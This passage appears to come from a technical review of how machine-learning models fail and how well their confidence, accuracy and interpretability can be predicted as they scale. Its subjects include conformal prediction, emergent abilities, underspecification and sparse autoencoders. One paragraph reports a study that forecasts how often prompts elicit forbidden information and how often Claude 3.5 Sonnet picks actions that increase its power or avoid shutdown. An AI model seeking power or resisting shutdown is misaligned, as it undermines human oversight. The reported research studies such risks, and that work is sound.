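How well calibrated the encoders were on clear images was almost unrelated to how well calibrated they were under cloud. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Referring the least confident cases to a person also stopped working as the shift grew. Under heavy cloud, setting aside the least confident tenth of the answers hardly raised the accuracy of the rest, because too many wrong answers had high confidence. Garg and colleagues' method for predicting accuracy also relies on the model's confidence,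 so it would probably greatly overestimate accuracy here.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders did worse because their internal representations changed less when the image got worse, which gave the classifier little indication that anything was wrong. Confident mistakes on heavily altered inputs made up about 14% of test cases for these encoders and 6% for the others. But one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had equally stable representations and the fewest confident mistakes of all, so stability can't fully explain the difference.

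The study doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two groups also differ in architecture and training. Individual results are mixed. Swin-Tiny, one of the smaller networks, was the best calibrated under medium cloud, with an ECE of 0.09. Its ECE was also 0.09 under medium motion blur, but a Vision Transformer with about ten times as many parameters had an ECE of 0.04.

Other corrections improved calibration in some conditions but worsened it in others. Ensembles of the simple classifiers reduced the error somewhat under medium cloud, but for one encoder they increased it under the heaviest cloud. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

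### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier, however large or badly calibrated.

Suppose engineers want sets of labels that include the correct one 90% of the time, and they have 99 labelled examples that the network did not train on. They give each example a score that is higher when the network assigned the correct label a lower probability, such as one minus that probability. They sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as a threshold. For a new picture, they score each possible label the same way and include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

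The guarantee follows from counting. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99 others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, ignoring ties. With $n$ examples and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, engineers use the score in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cutoff. A poor network still meets the guarantee, but it has to return larger sets of labels.

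The argument holds only if the new example is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. This condition usually fails when the new data come from a different distribution. If fog makes the correct label's score exceed the threshold 40% of the time, the sets contain the right answer only 60% of the time, and the method gives no warning.

The guarantee is also only an average. If 90% of patients have a common condition and 10% have a rare one, the sets can be right for 95% of the first group and only 45% of the second, and overall coverage is still 90%. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds also keep working under pure label shift, where the classes become more or less common but examples within each class look the same.

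To correct for covariate shift, engineers can weight each old example by how common its input is in the new data relative to the old. In the X-ray example, an image with a shadow would count 0.42/0.18, or about 2.3 times, and an image without one about 0.7 times. This restores the guarantee when the ratios are known, and approximately when engineers estimate them well. It cannot help with inputs unlike any in the old data, such as weather more extreme than any on record, because there are no examples to reweight. The weights would also be wrong if the change were in how common pneumonia is.

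An adaptive version makes no assumption about the shift, but needs the right answer after each prediction. It adjusts the miss rate it aims for, $a_t$, as it goes:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the desired miss rate, $m_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers $a_t$, so the next sets are larger. Adding up the steps over $T$ predictions gives

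$$\text{average miss rate} = \alpha + \frac{a_1 - a_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The value of $a_t$ stays roughly between zero and one. If it falls below zero, the method returns every label and cannot miss, which pushes $a_t$ back up, and if it rises above one, the method returns no labels and must miss, which pushes it back down. With a step of 0.01, the average miss rate over 10,000 predictions is therefore within about one percentage point of the target, however the data change. This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the method may still miss many times in a row just after a sudden change. It also doesn't work where the right answers never become available.

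Other adaptive methods use only unlabelled new inputs, and the X-ray argument fully applies to them. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct two hypothetical cases with the same training data and the same new inputs but different correct thresholds. Any method that covers every class in both cases without new labels has to return needlessly large prediction sets in one of them. Han and colleagues accept that methods without new labels can work well on shifts with a helpful structure.

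Their remedy is to label some of the new data. To have any chance of a useful threshold for each of $K$ classes, with a probability $\delta$ of failure, their method needs at least

$$\frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

labels per class. With 90% coverage and a 5% chance of failure, that is 57 labels per class for ten classes and 101 per class for a thousand. More labels make the thresholds more precise, and halving the error takes about four times as many. Rare classes are the main practical difficulty, since finding 57 examples of an uncommon disease may mean examining thousands of patients.

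### Language models whose knowledge changes

Further training can change what a language model knows, adding some facts and losing others, so a method that estimated its confidence well before may not do so afterwards, even on the same questions. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using successive versions of three open models that the developers had saved during training. They concentrated on questions that one version answered correctly and another wrongly. If confidence follows what the model knows, it should be higher in the version that is right.

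One method measured confidence as the probability a model gave its answer, summed over different wordings. Another trained a small add-on to report confidence, using either earlier versions of the model or, as an ideal case, the versions being tested. The table gives AUROC on questions from the quiz show Jeopardy.

| Model | Answer probability, all questions | Answer probability, changed questions | Add-on from earlier versions, changed questions | Add-on from tested versions, changed questions |
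|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.873 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| Marin 8B | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.825 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.893 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.840 |

Every model did well on the full set of questions, but part of that success depended little on what the model currently knew. On a second set of trivia questions, Wang and colleagues reused an earlier version's confidences for later versions. The AUROC was still about 0.83 to 0.85, because models tend to learn well-known facts early and never learn obscure ones. On the questions where knowledge had changed, the reused confidences were no better than chance. The answer probabilities did better, so they follow changes in knowledge to some extent.

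The two Olmo models allow a rough comparison of sizes. On the Jeopardy questions, answer probabilities tracked changes in the models' knowledge about equally well in both. The add-on confidence estimator carried over from earlier versions did worse in the larger model, both on these questions and on the other trivia set, where its AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.748 in the smaller model. This is some evidence that confidence estimators go out of date faster in larger models, but it comes from a single pair of models.

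Wang and colleagues also tested a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge other models' answers. On the changed questions, it matched the ideal add-on for Olmo 3 7B but did worse than the add-on for Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B. It could correctly answer fewer of the questions on which those two models had changed, so a fixed checker is likely to become less useful as the models it checks improve.

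Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hasegawa and colleagues, which found that directly editing individual facts inside a language model instead made it underconfident, as measured by its output probabilities.

Concept shift occurs when the facts change but the model doesn't. For example, a model whose training ended in 2024 may give a high probability to the name of the person who led a country that year. Its output will be the same whether or not that person has since left office, because the question and the training data are the same. Its confidence could still be right on average if it accounted for the time that had passed and how often leaders change. To do better on a particular country, the model needs newer information, such as web search results.

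## Whether the failures of larger models can be predicted

Confidence is often a poor warning of error on unfamiliar data, so people need other ways to anticipate a model's failures. They may want to predict how often it will fail, which inputs it will get wrong, or whether it will make the same mistake every time. Larger models usually fail less often, on changed data as well as familiar data, and researchers can often forecast by how much. It is harder to predict which inputs will cause the remaining failures, because these don't match people's sense of what is easy, and they seem to become less familiar as models grow. There is little evidence that size makes models more brittle, meaning more likely to fail when an input changes slightly.

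### Accuracy on changed data

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, and tested them on both familiar and changed data. For many kinds of change, a model's accuracy on familiar data almost determined its accuracy on changed data. The relation is close to a straight line after a rescaling that stretches the ends of the range:

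$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on changed data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. If $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is zero, a model that is 95% accurate on familiar data will be about 87.5% accurate on changed data, and one that is 99% accurate will reach about 95%.

The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is 1 when every point lies on the line. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, $R^2$ was 0.997 for a new collection of similar photographs. It was 0.990 for photographs with artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, along with settings such as regularisation, moved the model along the line. In these tests, a larger network was about as robust as one would predict from its accuracy on familiar data.

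Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Each class is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and the change in the data moves the clouds in a random direction and changes their spread. The move has almost no effect on a classifier that learned nothing about that direction, so every classifier loses accuracy according to the same rule. The explanation fails if the noise changes the shape of the clouds. Plain random noise on CIFAR-10 photographs gave an $R^2$ of 0.44, but noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs gave 0.93.

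The relation also did not hold for tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals were between about 50% (chance) and 95% accurate on samples from the new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can even reverse. When training data contain wrong labels and irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy on changed data.

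Where the line holds, researchers may be able to use it without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement doesn't require labels. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared methods for predicting accuracy on changed data, found that these methods fail when a misleading feature, such as the background, strongly predicts the class in some groups of pictures but not in others.

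### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Forecasts from smaller models are of little use if larger ones suddenly behave differently. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness usually comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has an answer of $L$ digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

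$$p^L.$$

If a model has an independent chance $p$ of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, then as $p$ rises evenly from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The ability seems to appear suddenly even though the model's accuracy on each digit improved steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Accuracy on long answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, so they had seemed to lack the ability partly because the test was too small to detect it. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

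*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to using the Brier score, summed over all the options, as evidence of smooth progress on multiple-choice questions. Suppose there are four options, each right equally often. A model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% has an average score of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 25% has a better (lower) score of 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The paper also found that performance on some tasks stays near chance until a model's loss on text falls below a certain level, even when measured with continuous scores.

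*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small networks that differed only in their random starting points. On addition problems longer than those in training, their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous score, the largest loss on any single token. Two networks of the same size can therefore fall on opposite sides of a jump in performance. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, still show jumps when the scoring rule is changed. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the inner workings of networks, had concluded that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

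Even without a jump, performance on a particular task can be hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on individual questions followed the computing power used in training. On a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one reduced that share to 40%. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score instead did not restore it.

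Larger models' failures are hard to predict because a forecast has to cover the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 2% as a model grows, but that of one wrong option rises from 0.5% to 3%, the model goes from right to wrong even though it now gives the right answer a higher probability. This may help explain why *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks.

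### Forecasting rare failures

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but people may send it billions a day after release. A failure that happens once in a million prompts will probably not show up in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk of such failures from small samples.

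The same prompt can produce different responses, so each prompt has some probability of causing a given failure, even if no failure occurs in the test. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for every test prompt and look at the highest values. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they found that it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\beta},$$

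where $C$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous test prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of causing the failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The left side falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of a third. Another drop of a third for each further factor of ten gives about 5% for one prompt in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested whether prompts would get models to reveal forbidden information, using 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which might increase its power or keep it from being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose that action were off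 by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, far less than the increase from testing to billions of uses. They also depend on future prompts resembling the test prompts, but people trying to misuse a model may change their prompts in response to its defences.

### Networks with the same score

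A forecast of the failure rate doesn't identify which inputs will fail. One obstacle to predicting them is underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on familiar data. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish these networks, so arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, determine how the chosen network behaves on unfamiliar data.

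D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 classifier that differed only in those random numbers. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a large BiT model pretrained on 300 million pictures. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
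| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed much more on damaged ones, and the best copies on ordinary photographs weren't reliably the best on damaged ones. This is compatible with the straight-line relation that Miller and colleagues found. Their line covers models with very different accuracies, so it can predict large differences well. It predicts almost no difference among copies with nearly equal accuracy, and the random choices account for most of the remaining differences in their accuracy on damaged photographs.

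The larger BiT models were far more accurate under every change. Two of them disagreed on 25% of the pictures of objects in unusual settings, while two ResNet-50s disagreed on 51%. But all the BiT copies shared their pretraining, which probably made them more alike. The two designs also differ in training data as well as size. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that underspecification may account for a growing share of the remaining errors as models are scaled up.

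It also affects confidence. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The two were calibrated almost identically on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly differently on a fifth. A hospital that had tested them only on the first four types would have had no reason to prefer either.

### Mistakes on easy questions

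If a model fails mainly on questions that people recognise as hard, they can still avoid many of its errors. In image classification, Alnemari and colleagues found that their smallest network also made most of the errors their largest network made. Zhou and colleagues found a less convenient pattern in language models.

The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition with numbers of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers rated difficulty from 0 to 100 using a survey of how often people expected an average person to fail. They tried 15 phrasings of each task and classified every response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that it did not answer the question.

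Human expectations partly predicted where the models would fail, since accuracy generally fell as questions got harder for people. But the larger, post-trained models still made mistakes on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, though on science questions GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

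The early models often gave no usable answer. GPT-4 nearly always gave one, but many of the answers that replaced non-answers were wrong. Non-answers seldom became more common as questions got harder, so they gave users little warning. The people Zhou and colleagues asked to check the models' responses often accepted wrong ones. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were reasonably safe, because people can check those quickly.

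To separate the effects of scale and post-training, Zhou and colleagues compared nine base models with post-trained versions of the same size. The post-trained versions avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Other studies have often found post-trained models to be less well calibrated too. Base models trained with more computing power also gave more wrong answers, but more right ones as well. Within the GPT-3 and BLOOM families, the base models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so most of the difference in computing power came from size.

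Scaling and post-training both made the models less sensitive to the wording of a question, which counts against the idea that larger models are more brittle. Some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty.

The study's main weakness is its broad definition of avoidance. The definition includes text that nobody could read as an answer, which made up much of the base models' output and is hardly a sign of prudence. Post-trained models more often avoided a question by explaining that they didn't know. Still, unusable text shows users that the model has failed, so they lose a warning when it disappears.

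Zhou and colleagues also emphasise the share of wrong answers among responses that are not correct. Suppose an early model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and avoids 50, while a later one answers 60 correctly, answers 38 wrongly and avoids 2. The share rises from 38% to 95%, so the later model is much worse by this measure. But a user who believes every answer would be misled by 60% of the early model's answers and only 39% of the later one's. Which model is more reliable depends on whether the user wants to know how often an answer is wrong or how often a model avoids questions it cannot answer correctly.

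Most of the people who rated difficulty were not experts, and tasks they find easy may be hard for a language model. Language models process text in tokens rather than letter by letter, so a short anagram may be harder for them than it looks. The study also left out models that reason at length before answering or use tools, such as a calculator, which should prevent errors in addition.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with models from 2025 or 2026. In a later document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. These examples show that such errors still occurred in late 2024, but not how often. Newer evidence on related points is mixed. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model declined far more questions, which shows that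 avoidance can return. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of problems from standard benchmarks. It traced this to overthinking encouraged by the prompt, and limiting the length of answers reversed the ranking. The larger models could solve these problems, but a user would have had little reason to expect shorter answers to be more accurate.

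### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that makes the same mistake every time is easier to study than one whose mistakes change from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

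Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer and approaches 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent. The main results use a version based on log probabilities, but versions based on squared error and right-or-wrong scoring gave similar patterns.

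To test the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU exam questions. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, the consistency of errors stayed about the same or fell, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

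Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in small networks they trained to imitate an algorithm that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. They conclude that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Some of the increase on hard questions may simply reflect improvement. Suppose there are two options and a model picks the right one in a share $q$ of its attempts. With squared error summed over the options, the incoherence is

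$$\frac{2q(1-q)}{2(1-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)} = q.$$

In this simple case, a model's incoherence on a question equals its accuracy, $q$. A model that improves from 10% to 40% on a hard question becomes four times as incoherent while making fewer mistakes. Over many questions, incoherence is an average of $q$ that gives the most weight to the questions with the most errors. On easy questions, a larger model can be less incoherent because its few remaining errors come mainly from questions it almost always gets wrong.

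The length of the reasoning mattered more than model size. In all the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, errors were less consistent on questions that took longer reasoning. At a given reasoning length, the errors of Qwen3 models of different sizes were almost equally consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion Hägele and colleagues drew from this result. Harder questions also take longer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so difficulty could be responsible. They partly address this by comparing attempts at the same question, where the longer attempts were less consistent than the shorter ones but about as accurate.

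Other objections concern what the measure means. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper switches between the technical and everyday meanings of "incoherence". A model that gives a different wrong answer each time may still reason coherently towards each one. RobertM also rejects the paper's prediction that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, arguing that experiments of this kind could not support it, whatever their results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

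Another critic pointed out that AI companies are already working hard to build systems that stay on course through long tasks. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's researchers, replied that companies are reducing total error and not trying to change how it divides into bias and variance. Bias and variance can both shrink while variance becomes a larger share of the remaining error.

The division matters in practice because a user can catch many inconsistent errors by asking the same question again, but not consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Repetition also helps little when a model acts in the world, since it often can't undo a step such as sending a payment.

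## Experiments on whether larger networks are easier to explain

People could anticipate more of a model's failures if they knew how it reaches its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they work may widen as models grow. Researchers can check this by applying the same explanation method to networks of different sizes. The results so far depend on what they try to explain. In image classifiers, single units are about equally hard to interpret at every size tested. Language models take more work to describe as they grow, but many facts become easier to read from their internal states.

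### Neurons, features and superposition

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron (or unit) in the layer. A network would be fairly easy to explain if each neuron responded to one feature, meaning a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being written in French. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

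One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It does this by assigning each feature a direction, a particular mixture of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model that compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter list of activations $h$ and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

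Suppose there are three features but only two neurons, $b$ is zero, and the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Reading the three features back gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two features are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition works well when features rarely occur together, but it makes single neurons harder to interpret, because the first neuron in this example takes part in all three features.

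A larger network has more neurons, which it could use to give more features a neuron of their own or to store more features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in four families of open language models. In their account, the average squared overlap between the directions that represent features is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so doubling a model's width halves the interference. They argue that this is an important reason why larger models predict text better.

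Sparse autoencoders are small separate networks that try to undo superposition. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the autoencoder turns a layer's activations $x$ into a much longer list of numbers called latents, keeps the $k$ largest, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the activations from what remains:

$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

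Training brings $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only a few latents can be active at once, researchers hope that each will correspond to a single feature.

### Guessing what activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether the units of larger image classifiers are easier for people to understand. They had reason to expect this, because larger networks have more units to spare and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

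In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. Between them were two new photographs, and the participant had to pick the one that strongly activated the unit. Guessing would be right half the time. In one condition the example images were real photographs, and in another they were synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate the unit. The researchers randomly chose 84 units from each of nine models, and 30 people judged each unit. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

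The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about a million pictures to 400 million. When the examples were real photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

The lack of improvement does not show that larger models are harder to explain. The newest designs scored below GoogLeNet, which Zimmermann and colleagues say hints at a regression. But with real photographs, most differences between models were not statistically significant. With synthetic images, scores seemed to decline as the models' accuracy rose, although the models also differed in design and training. The experiment is evidence against a large effect of size in either direction, at least up to 89 million parameters,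 which is small by current standards.

A score per unit also doesn't reflect how many units a network has. The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. If a larger network has ten times as many units and each is equally easy to interpret, explaining all of them takes ten times the work.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the photographs were the most extreme of the 50,000 or more available. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models using slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Performance dropped sharply with real examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. The units people understood best in the original test were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one.

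### A flaw in the test and a newer one

Participants can also pass this test by elimination. If the least activating images all show corn, a participant can reject a picture of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Guessing would have given 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a Vision Transformer, ViT-B/32.

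In the original study, the ResNet scored 83% and the Vision Transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, since the ResNet is 23 points above its baseline and the Vision Transformer about 26. But the ResNet had less room to improve. As a share of the distance from baseline to a perfect score, its gain is (83 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 57.5%, and the Vision Transformer's is 56.9%, which is practically a tie. Differences of a few points on this test therefore don't show that one network is more interpretable than another.

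Colin and colleagues designed a test that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong options. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each of six Vision Transformers, with ten latents for every neuron. Participants studied images that activated a latent and then clicked on the part of a new image they expected to activate it. A score of 50 means the clicks were no better than chance. Other participants described the latents in words, and the researchers measured how closely descriptions of the same latent agreed. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

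| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Participants' confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

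ViT-S and ViT-B have the same basic design, but ViT-B has about four times as many parameters. ViT-B scored higher on both measures, which is the opposite of what critics of large networks would expect, but this is only one pair of models. The two were level on a third measure, how well the descriptions fitted the images. The other four models are about the same size as ViT-B, but their click scores were 6 to 15 points lower, so training made more difference than size among these models.

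The best predictor of a latent's interpretability was how concentrated its response was. People more easily understood latents that responded to a small part of an image than those that responded to large, diffuse areas. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages concentrated responses, did much better than DINOv2. People were most confident about DINOv2 even though it had the lowest click score, so confidence is a poor guide to actual understanding.

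Colin and colleagues also found no significant relation between interpretability and accuracy. But with six models, a rank correlation has to exceed roughly 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, so more accurate models could still be moderately harder to interpret.

Such tests may soon cover many more networks. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced an automatic measure of interpretability that correlates well with human scores. Colin and colleagues report that, on this measure, models differ mainly in how many units they have that are extremely hard to interpret.

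### Language models explaining neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated both writing and scoring explanations of neurons. GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation, such as "references to sport". A second copy of GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

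They applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes on the study, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), scores fell steeply as the explained model grew. Scores rose only slowly as the explaining model became more capable.

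This is some of the most direct evidence for the critics, but it may apply more to neurons than to whole models. Scores were lower in later layers, and OpenAI, where the researchers worked, suggested that this might be why the method did poorly on larger models. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons. The directions they found scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons, so much of the layer was apparently explainable in terms of directions. Retraining the model with a different formula for computing neurons' activations also raised scores.

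The scores are also a weak test of understanding. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" earned a high score, although it was much too broad. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates even in those with the highest confidence. They also altered the neurons to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the explanations implied, and found little or no such effect.

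### Larger models need larger autoencoders

If single neurons are the wrong units, sparse autoencoders might give a fairer comparison. Gao and colleagues trained them on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, keeping 32 latents active each time. The autoencoders needed more latents on larger models to rebuild the activations with the same error. Each doubling of the number of latents also reduced the error less on larger models.

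Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and rebuilt activations from one layer of GPT-4. With the rebuilt activations in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. Yet the autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, which is the usual measure. That measure compares the autoencoder with setting all the activations to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. If a model's loss is 2 normally and 12 with the activations set to zero, recovering 98.2% of the difference still leaves the loss at 2.18, and that increase can make a language model much worse.

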